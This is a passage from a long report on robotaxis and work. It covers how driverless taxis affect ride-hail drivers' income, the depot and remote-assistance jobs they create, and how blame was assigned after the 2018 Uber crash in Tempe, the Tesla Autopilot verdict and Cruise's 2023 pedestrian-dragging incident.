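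Shen and colleagues studied riders and did not measure drivers' incomes. Yu and colleagues studied taxi drivers in Wuhan, where Baidu's robotaxis were charging far less than ordinary taxis. Using more than 200,000 daily income records, they estimated that robotaxis reduced taxi drivers' income by 10.9% in the short run. Their difference-in-differences method compared the change in income for drivers exposed to robotaxis with the change for other drivers over the same period. In a separate survey, they found that robotaxis had led taxi drivers to work longer hours, feel more stress and look for other jobs. If hours rose by 5%, for example, a 10.9% fall in daily income would be a 15% fall in hourly income.

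The Wuhan result is better evidence of cause than Gridwise's, but it doesn't transfer directly to American cities. Waymo has been charging more than Uber, so it takes fewer riders from human drivers than a service with very low fares would. The Wuhan result may be a better guide to what happens if Waymo cuts its prices.

Uber's history shows that drivers' pay can fall even when the market grows. An Oxford study of American cities, reported by Fortune (2017), found that Uber's arrival increased employment among waged and self-employed drivers but reduced waged taxi drivers' earnings by up to 10%.

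### The Atlanta drivers' proposal

The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union complained to the city council about falling pay in August 2026. According to Axios, the union's representative, Liza Ramsey, said it has no aggregated data showing a fall in income. Members share stories and screenshots of their earnings in a WhatsApp group. Ramsey also acknowledged that petrol, insurance and maintenance costs might be part of the problem.

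Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, says that human drivers in Atlanta and Austin are "making more money". He also says that Uber is recruiting fewer drivers in both cities, partly to protect current drivers' earnings. This could well protect their earnings, but it doesn't help the people Uber would otherwise have recruited. Gridwise's figures are inconclusive. Atlanta was not among the cities where hourly pay fell in late 2025, and the platform fee rate there dropped from 18.4% to 13.1% between spring 2024 and spring 2026. But a citywide average could hide large losses for drivers who relied on the neighbourhoods that Waymo serves.

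The union wants a fee of 50 cents to $1 on every robotaxi ride to pay for a transition fund, which would offer displaced drivers job training and grants. Waymo's cars had covered 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta by March 2026. Hubbard's California figures imply about eight miles per ride, including the miles driven empty. At that rate, the Atlanta cars had provided roughly 675,000 rides, and the fee would have raised about $340,000 to $675,000.

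Official statistics barely cover ride-hail drivers, so any figure per driver depends on an assumed number of drivers. If Atlanta has 10,000, the fee on a million rides would provide $50 to $100 per driver. If the fund helped only the 1,000 who had lost most, they would each get $500 to $1,000. That might cover a short course but would not replace an income. Drivers in the United States earn an average of $15.78 per trip, so the fee would replace about 3 to 6% of the pay lost on each trip that a robotaxi takes from a driver. Full compensation would need a fee many times larger, and riders would probably pay much of it.

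Waymo has offered to create a one-off $20 million fund for displaced drivers and argues that its industry will create new jobs supporting the cars. If the union's fee applied to all of Waymo's half a million weekly rides across the country, it would raise the same amount in 40 to 80 weeks, and the revenue would keep growing with the number of rides.

Ramsey argues for the fee on the grounds that companies that profit from replacing workers should help those workers move on. Atlanta's taxi drivers might find this hard to accept, since many of them lost fares to Uber and Lyft drivers a decade ago. Ride-hail drivers are asking for help that taxi drivers rarely got. But that history is at least as good a reason to think the city should have helped taxi drivers as it is to refuse ride-hail drivers help now.

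The union's other proposals might do more for drivers' incomes. It wants the city and the airport to bar robotaxis from picking up passengers at Hartsfield-Jackson, where human drivers have a reliable supply of fares. A driver who would otherwise lose two $30 airport trips a week would keep about $3,000 a year before costs, far more than the fund is likely to pay. Arriving passengers would have fewer cars to choose from. The union has also suggested capping the number of robotaxis. But Georgia law broadly permits robotaxis, and some of these measures would need state action.

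The union also wants the companies to report more data, which would cost them little. Uber and Lyft have records of every completed trip, including those by drivers who have since quit. With monthly figures for pay, hours and waiting times in each part of the city, starting before June 2025, researchers could compare drivers inside and outside Waymo's area and find out whether the screenshots in the WhatsApp group are typical.

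## The work that remains around a driverless taxi

Waymo responds to drivers who fear for their income partly by saying that robotaxis also create jobs. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, goes further in *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs* (Burleigh, 2026), saying of cities where Waymo has operated for a few years that "we haven't eliminated jobs". That may be literally true, because ride-hail drivers are contractors and have no job to eliminate, but they can still lose income. The important question for them is whether they could live on the new work instead.

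### What a taxi driver does besides driving

In *Shifting, Not Shrinking?*, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023) listed nine tasks involved in providing a taxi ride and worked out who does each with and without a driver.

| Task | Taxi or ride-hail car | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, refuelling or charging | Driver | Service technician |
| Helping passengers in the car | Driver | Nobody |
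| Answering passengers' questions | Driver, sometimes with an app | Remote assistant and app |
| Driving | Driver | Vehicle |
| Dealing with breakdowns and crashes | Driver | Field support agent |
| Collecting the fare | Taxi driver or ride-hail app | App |
| Matching cars with passengers | Dispatcher or software | App |
| Monitoring and advising from a distance | Mostly nobody | Remote assistant |
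| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic |

Kaplan and colleagues took 11 rides in a public robotaxi service in the summer of 2022, then interviewed 13 experts on regulation and operations, who together knew six companies. For human-driven cars, they relied on two earlier studies, one based largely on interviews with San Francisco drivers and the other partly on 160 hours of driving for a ride-hail app. They stopped interviewing when new interviewees mentioned no new tasks or roles, so their list is probably fairly complete for its time. But few companies could charge for rides then, and experts may not know what a night shift in a depot is like. The researchers also left out the people who program the cars and prepare their training data, and did not estimate how many jobs would appear or disappear.

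Researchers have found that robotaxi companies resemble traditional taxi firms more than Uber, because they spend money on vehicles and on people to look after them. Part of the new employment is work that ride-hail drivers used to do unpaid. For example, depot workers earn a wage for vacuuming the cars.

Kaplan's doctoral dissertation, *AI Behind the Wheel* (2025), describes three ways in which roles change when a taxi service automates: distributing, consolidating and scaffolding. The driver's job seems to be distributed. According to GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), Kaplan told a Nashville newspaper that removing the driver splits the work among remote operators, customer support, maintenance staff and people who coordinate the response to incidents. The dissertation also finds that robotaxis are cheaper to run than ordinary taxis,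 although labour remains a significant cost. The comparison depends most on how many miles each car covers and how much of the time it is in use.

### How many jobs replace how many drivers

Nashville has some of the best public figures on depot jobs. Waymo owns the cars and supplies the driving technology, while Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive cleans, charges, inspects and repairs the cars, according to The Next Web's *Waymo robotaxis go live on the Lyft app in Nashville*. In *Flexdrive by Lyft’s Next Era of AV Fleet Management Starts in Nashville*, Flexdrive's chief executive, Parks (2026), promised more than 70 full-time jobs in the area. Byrom (2026) reported in *Hundreds Of Waymo Vehicles To Be Added In Nashville Fleet* that the depot was due to open on 12 October.

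Lyft has said only that the depot will serve hundreds of cars, so suppose it serves 200. At 18 rides per car per day, roughly Waymo's national average, those cars would provide 3,600 rides a day, or 25,200 a week. A full-time driver who completes two rides an hour for 40 hours a week provides 80, so the same number of rides would take 315 drivers.

The taxis need remote staff in addition to the 70 people at the depot. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time in February, when the company was providing over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 agents on duty day and night takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or 294 people working 40 hours each. In proportion, 25,200 rides a week would need about 19 of those people.

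| | 50 cars | 200 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Rides a day | 900 | 3,600 |
| Full-time drivers for the same rides | 79 | 315 |
| Depot staff | 70 | 70 |
| Remote staff | 5 | 19 |

With 200 cars, 89 workers do what would otherwise take 315 drivers. With 50 cars, the numbers of workers and drivers are almost equal. The Nashville fleet had about 50 cars in the summer of 2026, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Former Lyft Drivers Get Jobs Cleaning the Robotaxis That Replaced Them*. So Mawakana's claim could look right in a city where the company has hired depot workers for cars that haven't arrived yet.

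The least certain assumption is that 70 people can look after 200 cars. Parks says that crews clean and charge each car two or three times a day, which would mean about 500 depot visits a day. If everyone works five days a week, 50 people are there on an average day, and each handles ten visits in an eight-hour shift, or one every 48 minutes. That seems manageable even if some of them are managers or mechanics. Flexdrive would probably need more people for 400 cars.

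The sum also leaves out roadside crews, customer support and the drivers who test Waymo's technology. Even if including them doubled the total to 178, it would be little more than half of 315. However, some robotaxi rides are trips that nobody would have taken with a human driver. If a fifth of them are, the work lost falls from 315 drivers' worth to 252.

Burleigh quotes a more optimistic estimate from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that companies would need about 190 workers to build and service every 1,000 automated vehicles they put on the road each year. But 1,000 robotaxis providing 125 rides a week each would do the work of about 1,560 full-time drivers. That is only one new job for every eight drivers' worth of work, even though the estimate includes factory workers who may live in another state.

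The number of jobs per car will probably fall. One of Kaplan's interviewees imagined robotaxis that drive themselves to the charger and through the car wash at night. Waymo has advertised for a *Machine Learning Engineer, Depot Automation* at $175,000 to $215,000 a year, a job few former drivers are likely to qualify for.

### Work at the depot

Two former Lyft drivers now working at Flexdrive's Nashville operation told *Business Insider* that they preferred their new jobs. Landymore (2026), who summarises the interviews in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*, notes that Lyft arranged them. Chauncy Thompson inspects, charges and cleans the cars and checks their tyres, much as he did with his own, and likes the consistent hours. Jonathan Baines enjoys the technology and sees a career in it, though he misses talking to people.

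Baines is not a typical driver. He ran operations at the department store Nordstrom before Flexdrive hired him to lead a team, according to *The unexpected superpower behind Lyft's new AV depot* (Conlisk, 2026), an article on Lyft's own site. He still drives for Lyft in his spare time.

A worker at a San Francisco depot gave a much less positive account to Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*. The outlet, Bay Area Current, is openly hostile to Waymo and calls its cars "job stealers on wheels", so it had as much reason as Lyft to choose a worker who supported its view. The anonymous worker was employed by Transdev, a contractor. According to The A.V. Club's *Read This*, the job paid $29 an hour and included transferring data from the cars and cleaning up human and animal waste. Transdev offered the job without an interview, which the worker took as a sign that the company needed labour and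 didn't much care who it hired.

Transdev's *Site Autonomous Vehicle Care*, an advertisement for a job cleaning automated vehicles in San Francisco, offers $26 to $30 an hour with health insurance, a retirement plan and at least two weeks' holiday. Ride-hail drivers nationwide were making $24.41 an hour in spring 2026, before paying for their cars. A driver who spends a quarter of that on the car keeps about $18. Pay is higher in San Francisco than in most places, so the real gap is probably smaller, but few drivers there are likely to earn less by moving to the depot. Lyft's announcement of the Nashville jobs doesn't mention wages.

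Depot workers are also employees, so they can usually claim unemployment benefit if the work ends, and federal law protects their right to form a union. They spend less time in traffic and don't have to deal with drunk passengers, although they may have to clean up after them. But their employer is often a contractor, and they could lose their jobs if Waymo gives the contract to another firm.

Drivers who move to depot work give up control over their day. A ride-hail driver can stop at three to collect a child from school, while Transdev wants people who can work early mornings, evenings or weekends. Baines earned most of his income from Lyft while acting and making music, which would be harder to combine with fixed shifts. This independence has limits, since drivers don't set their fares and those who need the money have to work when passengers want to travel. The depot job looks better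 on most counts for someone who drives full-time to pay the rent, but it would probably be useless to a student who drives between classes.

Some of the new work has neither a steady employer nor much independence. A Waymo car can't drive off when passengers leave a door open, and the company has paid gig workers up to $24 to close it, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid*. That is good money for closing a door, but workers can't plan a month's income around it because the work depends on passengers forgetting.

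### Remote assistance

Depots have to be near the passengers, but remote staff can work almost anywhere. According to Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, its remote agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, with about half in each country. The most senior agents, who deal with crashes and the police, are all in the United States. A displaced driver in Phoenix might be able to apply for one of the Arizona jobs, but a driver in San Francisco or Nashville would have to move. Of the 19 remote workers in the sum above, nine or ten would be in the Philippines. They may need the work as much as American drivers do, but their wages don't replace the income those drivers lose.

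*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that Waymo was the only one of seven companies with remote staff abroad. Tesla wrote in its reply to the senator that all its remote operators are employees in Austin or Palo Alto, and that it tries to choose people with ride-hailing or similar experience. That hiring policy is more useful to a former driver than a general promise of jobs, though Tesla did not disclose how many operators it has.

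All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need assistance. Waymo also told Markey that its ratio of agents to vehicles was confidential, although its published figures work out at about one agent on duty for every 43 cars. It expects to need less help per mile as the technology improves.

Waymo's agents are closely supervised. They work set shifts, including one from 9 pm to 6 am, and may not bring personal devices onto the floor. The company measures how accurately and how fast they respond, and an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification until they have retrained. Agents can log out when tired, and the system sends their requests to someone else. Waymo did not publish their pay. The work carries responsibility for safety. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it wrong information.

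### Which drivers could take the new jobs

Half of the people Flexdrive had hired for the Nashville depot by April 2026 were current or former Lyft drivers, and Lyft gives drivers priority for interviews. If that share holds, drivers will get 35 of the 70 jobs. A fleet of 200 cars would replace the work of 315 full-time drivers, so about one in nine could take a depot job. In practice, the lost work would be spread across more people. If they drove an average of 12.6 hours a week, there would be 1,000 of them, and most would not get one of the 35 full-time jobs.

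Transdev's cleaning job is entry-level, but it still excludes some people who can drive for a living. Applicants may have to lift 45 pounds, bend, crawl and work outdoors in the rain. A 63-year-old with a bad back can often drive all day, but cannot do this work. Applicants must also be able to interpret written rules and write clearly, whereas a driver with limited English can get by with the app's directions. Transdev also requires unrestricted permission to work in the United States, with no future need for sponsorship, which could rule out some immigrants on temporary permits.

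Sitting at a screen is easier on the back, and Motional, another robotaxi company, employs a few remote agents who cannot get a driving licence because of physical disabilities. But Waymo requires its agents to have a licence and at least five years of clean driving, and to pass tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. A colour-blind driver who has carried passengers safely for 20 years might therefore fail.

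Professional drivers' knowledge of the streets could help them in roadside work, but Kaplan and colleagues found that many field support agents had previously been the companies' own safety drivers. Waymo pays for scholarships for technicians and has helped Bronx Community College set up an automotive course. These could suit a 25-year-old, but they are less help to someone with a car loan who can't spend months studying. Kaplan and colleagues doubted that immigrant drivers who had been unable to find full-time waged work could realistically move into the industry. The Nashville Scene predicted that the new jobs would be fewer and more technical, and that many would be outside Nashville.

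### Bags, doors and company

The work assigned to "nobody" in the task table matters most to passengers who need help. A good driver puts a suitcase in the boot, folds a walking frame, finds the right hospital entrance and waits until the passenger is safely indoors. One of Kaplan's interviewees said that "very little technology" replaces "the people helping people part". Companies are working on automatic ramps and wheelchair restraints, but disabilities vary too much for one design to suit everyone. Another interviewee had seen a remote agent remind a passenger to fasten a seat belt, but a remote agent can't fasten it for them.

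Human drivers don't always provide this help, either. A disability group that sued Lyft says the company offers vehicles that can carry fixed-frame wheelchairs in only nine cities. Some passengers also prefer to ride without a driver. Kaplan and colleagues cite a pilot programme in which some women preferred the driverless car because taxi or ride-hail drivers had assaulted them.

An attendant in the car could restore much of what the others lose, and many displaced drivers could do the job without retraining. Passengers may also want one. In Kaplan's dissertation, an October 2021 survey of 1,694 people around Washington, DC, found that on average they would pay extra for an automated ride only if an attendant was on board. Few of them could have tried a robotaxi by then, and passengers in Waymo's cities have since paid to ride without an attendant. Putting an attendant on every ride would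 also cost about as much as a driver. A company could instead send one only when a passenger asks for help, which would cost less but provide far fewer jobs.

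## The 2018 Uber crash and the blame placed on its operator

A safety operator rides in an automated vehicle to watch it and take over when it fails, unlike an attendant, who rides in a driverless taxi to help passengers. Rafaela Vasquez had driven for Uber and Lyft for about two years when Uber's self-driving unit hired her as a safety operator in 2017. On 18 March 2018, the car she was supervising in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. No self-driving car had killed a pedestrian before. Vasquez is the only person prosecutors charged over the death.

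### What the car detected

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car, a Volvo to which Uber had added its own sensors and software, was travelling at about 44 mph at night on a lit road with a 45 mph limit. Its radar detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, far enough for the car to stop without braking hard, but the software kept changing its classification of her.

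| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Moving along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
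| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Warning sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |

The software used an object's past positions to predict where it would go next, but it discarded them whenever the object's classification changed, so each time it treated Herzberg as a new object with no history of movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for such crossings, using motorised dummies on a closed course.

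Uber had also programmed the software to wait one second in any emergency that called for hard braking, because it sometimes reacted to hazards that did not exist. The operator was supposed to act during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound a warning and slow down gently. On the night of the crash, the warning came when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

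The wait probably mattered. Uber had capped automatic braking at 0.71 g, which was less than the car could manage on that road. If the car had braked at this limit as soon as the software detected the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39. The actual speed would have been somewhat higher, because brakes take time to reach full force and Uber's software restricted how quickly the force could build. But even a smaller reduction in speed would have improved her chances of survival.

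The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. With the standard braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had a stake in the result, but British researchers who tested the same model with a dummy and a bicycle also found that it either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

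### What Vasquez was doing

While the car was moving on public roads that night, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone, which was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

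Vasquez has disputed part of this. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators reported problems, but the tablet's records show that she wasn't. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), her lawyers later said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on a second phone. If so, an Uber program was part of the distraction. The case never went to trial, so no jury decided between the two versions.

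### How Uber staffed the job

For many operators the job was a step up. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that Uber recruited people from cleaning crews, delivery work and ordinary Uber driving, and paid them about $20 to $24 an hour with full benefits. At first they worked in pairs. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to check what the system had detected.

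In autumn 2017 Uber put the tablet in its cars and cut the crew to one. It told Wired that cost was not a factor, but it told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test cars, which would get more miles from the same staff. Managers were pressing operators to "crush miles" at the time, and by late 2017 the cars were covering 84,000 miles a week.

If two people each fail to notice a hazard one time in ten, and their lapses are independent, both will miss it one time in a hundred. Removing one person then makes a miss ten times as likely. Removing Uber's second operator probably had a smaller effect, because that operator had a laptop to attend to and no brake pedal. But a colleague in the next seat also discourages phone use. Two operators whom Uber fired for taking photos while working alone told Wired that they would never have done it with someone else in the car.

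Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a colleague. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It fired nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked a recording of Vasquez, who had received a bonus for her work in late 2017.

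Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers. He complained that some operators seemed poorly trained and urged the company to put a second person back in each car.

### Who faced charges

The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the decision about charges to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. Her one-page letter gives no reasons. She sent the case back to Maricopa County, whose prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez faced four to eight years in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

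The NTSB named more parties than the prosecutors did.

| | NTSB's finding | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Probable cause: failed to watch the road because of her phone | Guilty plea and probation |
| Uber | Contributing: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, too little done about inattention | No criminal charge; settlements with Herzberg's family |
| Herzberg | Contributing: crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs | Died in the crash |
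| Arizona's transport department | Contributing: insufficient oversight of testing | No charge |

The two columns cover different questions. The NTSB investigates to prevent accidents, and under federal rules it does not assign fault or blame. A prosecutor has to prove a crime, and an operator can be guilty of one even if others also contributed to the death. So the charge against Vasquez is defensible. The decision not to charge Uber is harder to judge because Polk did not explain it.

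### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

According to Newsday, the prosecutor told the court, "The defendant had one job and one job only." That job was to keep watch, which people do badly. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial and report the occasional jumps that were twice as long as usual. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half-hour.

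Reliable automation makes the problem worse. In a 1993 experiment that the NTSB cites, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to supervise an automated system while doing two other tasks by hand. People caught about four-fifths of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about a third when its reliability was constant. The NTSB calls this tendency to stop checking "automation complacency".

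However, the difference disappeared in Parasuraman's experiment when monitoring was the only task. This seems to support the prosecutor's case, but the experimental sessions were shorter than Vasquez's shifts, and people with nothing to do for hours tend to get distracted. According to Wired, when Google let employees test its self-driving cars on their commutes in 2013, they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and fell asleep. Google ended the trial within weeks and decided to build cars that would not need a person to watch them.

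Vasquez was on her 73rd trip around the same loop in automated mode. In 39 minutes on public roads that night, the car had prompted her to take over once, for a few seconds. Marc Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB explained why someone in her position would stop paying attention and then "inexplicably" named her as the probable cause. His complaint about emphasis is fair, though the NTSB did list Uber's failure to deal with complacency among the contributing factors.

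Complacency also doesn't explain everything Vasquez did. The show began streaming at 9:16 pm, a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so she did not turn to it after a long, dull stretch of driving that evening. Complacency might still explain why she thought streaming the show was safe after 72 uneventful loops.

### The moral crumple zone and the responsibility gap

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

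The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour well enough to control it. A machine that keeps learning may harm someone in a way that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen, and then nobody meets the conditions for blame.

In a moral crumple zone, the operator receives blame that somebody else deserves, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody deserves it. An investigation that looks beyond the operator can correct misplaced blame, but it can't close a responsibility gap, because there is no culprit to find. Society would have to decide in advance who pays for the harm, whether or not they did anything wrong.

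Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She could have taken control of the car at any moment by touching the brake or the wheel. Uber paid her to watch the road and banned phones, but she did not watch. One of the operators fired for taking a photo told Wired that what Vasquez did was far worse than what he had done. An operator who kept her eyes on the road for two hours but let her mind wander and missed Herzberg would fit the description much better.

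Vasquez deserves some of the blame because Uber paid her to watch, but she did not switch off Volvo's braking, program the one-second wait or send the second operator away. Had any one of these decisions been different, Herzberg might have survived Vasquez's inattention. Uber also knew from its disciplinary cases that operators looked at their phones. In the criminal case, Vasquez took the blame for other people's decisions as well as her own inattention.

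There is less evidence of a responsibility gap. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the software would classify Herzberg as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. But Uber expected a system under development to make mistakes, which is why it employed operators, so it can't escape blame by saying that it didn't foresee this particular mistake. The other failures came from ordinary human decisions, some of which were written into the software.

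It may still have been difficult to find anyone at Uber who was guilty of a crime. Different people probably made the decisions about braking, staffing and supervision, and each could assume that an attentive operator would make up for any weakness. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It is much older than machine learning, and a company can often reduce it by making one person responsible for safety. In 2018, Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, and its head of operations also did the work of a safety manager, with no background in safety management.

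The NTSB describes Uber's system as an attempt at Level 4 that was still under test, and Uber told operators to watch constantly. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the case, instead classifies the car as Level 3 and asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. At Level 3, Vasquez would have been entitled to look away until the alert, which came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. Because operators had been told to watch constantly, the late alert is stronger evidence that Uber's design was flawed than that Vasquez was innocent.

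### How a Florida jury divided the blame

In August 2025 a Miami jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found a driver and a company each partly responsible for another fatal crash. The driver, George McGee, was a private motorist using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that requires constant attention. While driving in Key Largo in April 2019, he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Tesla went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

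According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jurors found Tesla 33% responsible. They ordered it to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo as its share of the compensatory damages, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

| | Full amount | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59.0m | $39.5m | $19.5m |
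| Angulo | $70.0m | $46.9m | $23.1m |
| All compensatory damages | $129.0m | $86.4m | $42.6m |
| Punitive damages | $200.0m | none | $200.0m |

Tesla owes about $243 million, more than four-fifths of it in punitive damages. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in August.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly a company behaved, not on its share of responsibility for the harm, and a company that was 33% responsible could still have behaved terribly. The foundation's more relevant argument is that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides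 v. Tesla Inc* (2026) objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tripling Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages would limit punitive damages to $127.8 million and reduce the total bill to about $170 million. If the court instead tripled the full $129 million, the limit would be $387 million and would not reduce the award.

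The verdict is encouraging for anyone who worries about moral crumple zones, because the jury blamed a distracted driver without excusing the company. But a similar verdict would not have helped Vasquez much. Employers usually have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, so Uber would probably have paid most of any damages however a jury had split the fault. It settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, for a sum that the daughter said was in the low millions. Vasquez was still sentenced to probation, which Uber could not serve for her.

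### Safety operators today

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car. According to the NTSB, it limited time behind the wheel to four hours a shift and installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. The chime would probably have interrupted Vasquez long before the car reached Herzberg. The reports also give a company a detailed record of the operator's lapses, which prosecutors could use against the operator after a crash.

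In 2020 Uber announced the sale of its self-driving unit to Aurora for $4 billion (BusinessLIVE, *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). Aurora's test trucks in California now carry safety operators. Automation has created this driving work for truckers, at least for a time, and the law the Teamsters want would make it permanent.

Monitoring an automated truck gets harder as the truck improves. An operator who covers 500 miles a shift in a truck that needs help once every 10,000 miles has to step in once every 20 shifts, or about once a month. If the truck becomes ten times as reliable, that falls to once every 200 shifts, which is most of a working year, but the operator may still have only a few seconds to react. A law that required an operator in every cab without limiting hours or checking attention would preserve truckers' jobs, but many of them would be doing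 the kind of work Vasquez did.

Robotaxi companies are trying to operate without safety operators, as Tesla has begun to do in Austin. Operators can also lose their jobs abruptly. Two months after the crash, Uber laid off its entire Tempe staff of nearly 300, including operators who had done nothing wrong. Some safety operators later find roadside work with robotaxi companies, but a criminal case makes any job harder to get. Vasquez told Wired that when she applied to Taco Bell, the restaurant suggested she try again once her legal problems had settled.

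## Who answers when nobody is driving: California and Britain

Prosecutors could charge Rafaela Vasquez because she was sitting behind the wheel. In a robotaxi that seat is empty, and responsibility for a crash has to be divided into four questions: who compensates the victim, who is punished, who must fix the fault, and who must explain what happened. After an ordinary crash, the answer to most of these is the driver, whose insurer usually pays. When a robotaxi crashes, several companies and agencies may share these duties, and there may be nobody to punish. California has mostly settled these questions after something went wrong, while Britain wrote its answers into law before it had a commercial robotaxi service.

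### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi then hit her too and stopped. The robotaxi's software mistook the collision for a side impact and began to pull over, its usual response to a minor crash, dragging the woman along the street underneath the car. She survived with severe injuries, and the human driver drove away. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

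Cruise employees met officials the next day. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, mentions claims that Cruise paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. Lawyers hired by Cruise found instead that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run and test cars without a driver, and Cruise never got them back.

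The federal road safety regulator later fined Cruise $1.5 million, and California's utilities regulator fined it $112,500. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and paid another $500,000. The prosecutors agreed in return to drop the charge if the company met certain conditions for three years. All three penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were for what Cruise concealed, and it paid no fine for dragging the woman. General Motors had by then spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

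The other consequences were larger. Cruise reportedly settled with the woman for $8 million to $12 million. It recalled all 950 of its cars to change how the software responded to a collision. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off about 900 employees, a quarter of its staff. Contract workers who cleaned and charged the cars also lost their jobs, although they had no part in the crash or the false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. It blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding the service, so the crash was probably not the only reason.

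A taxi driver who did the same thing might have avoided a serious charge for the dragging if he didn't know anyone was under the car. He would still have had to explain why he didn't get out and look, and he could have lost his job. He would have risked much more than Cruise did by filing a false report, because the federal law that prosecutors used against the company allows up to 20 years in prison for a person, though judges rarely go near the maximum. Prosecutors announced no charges against any individual at Cruise.

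### Notices instead of tickets

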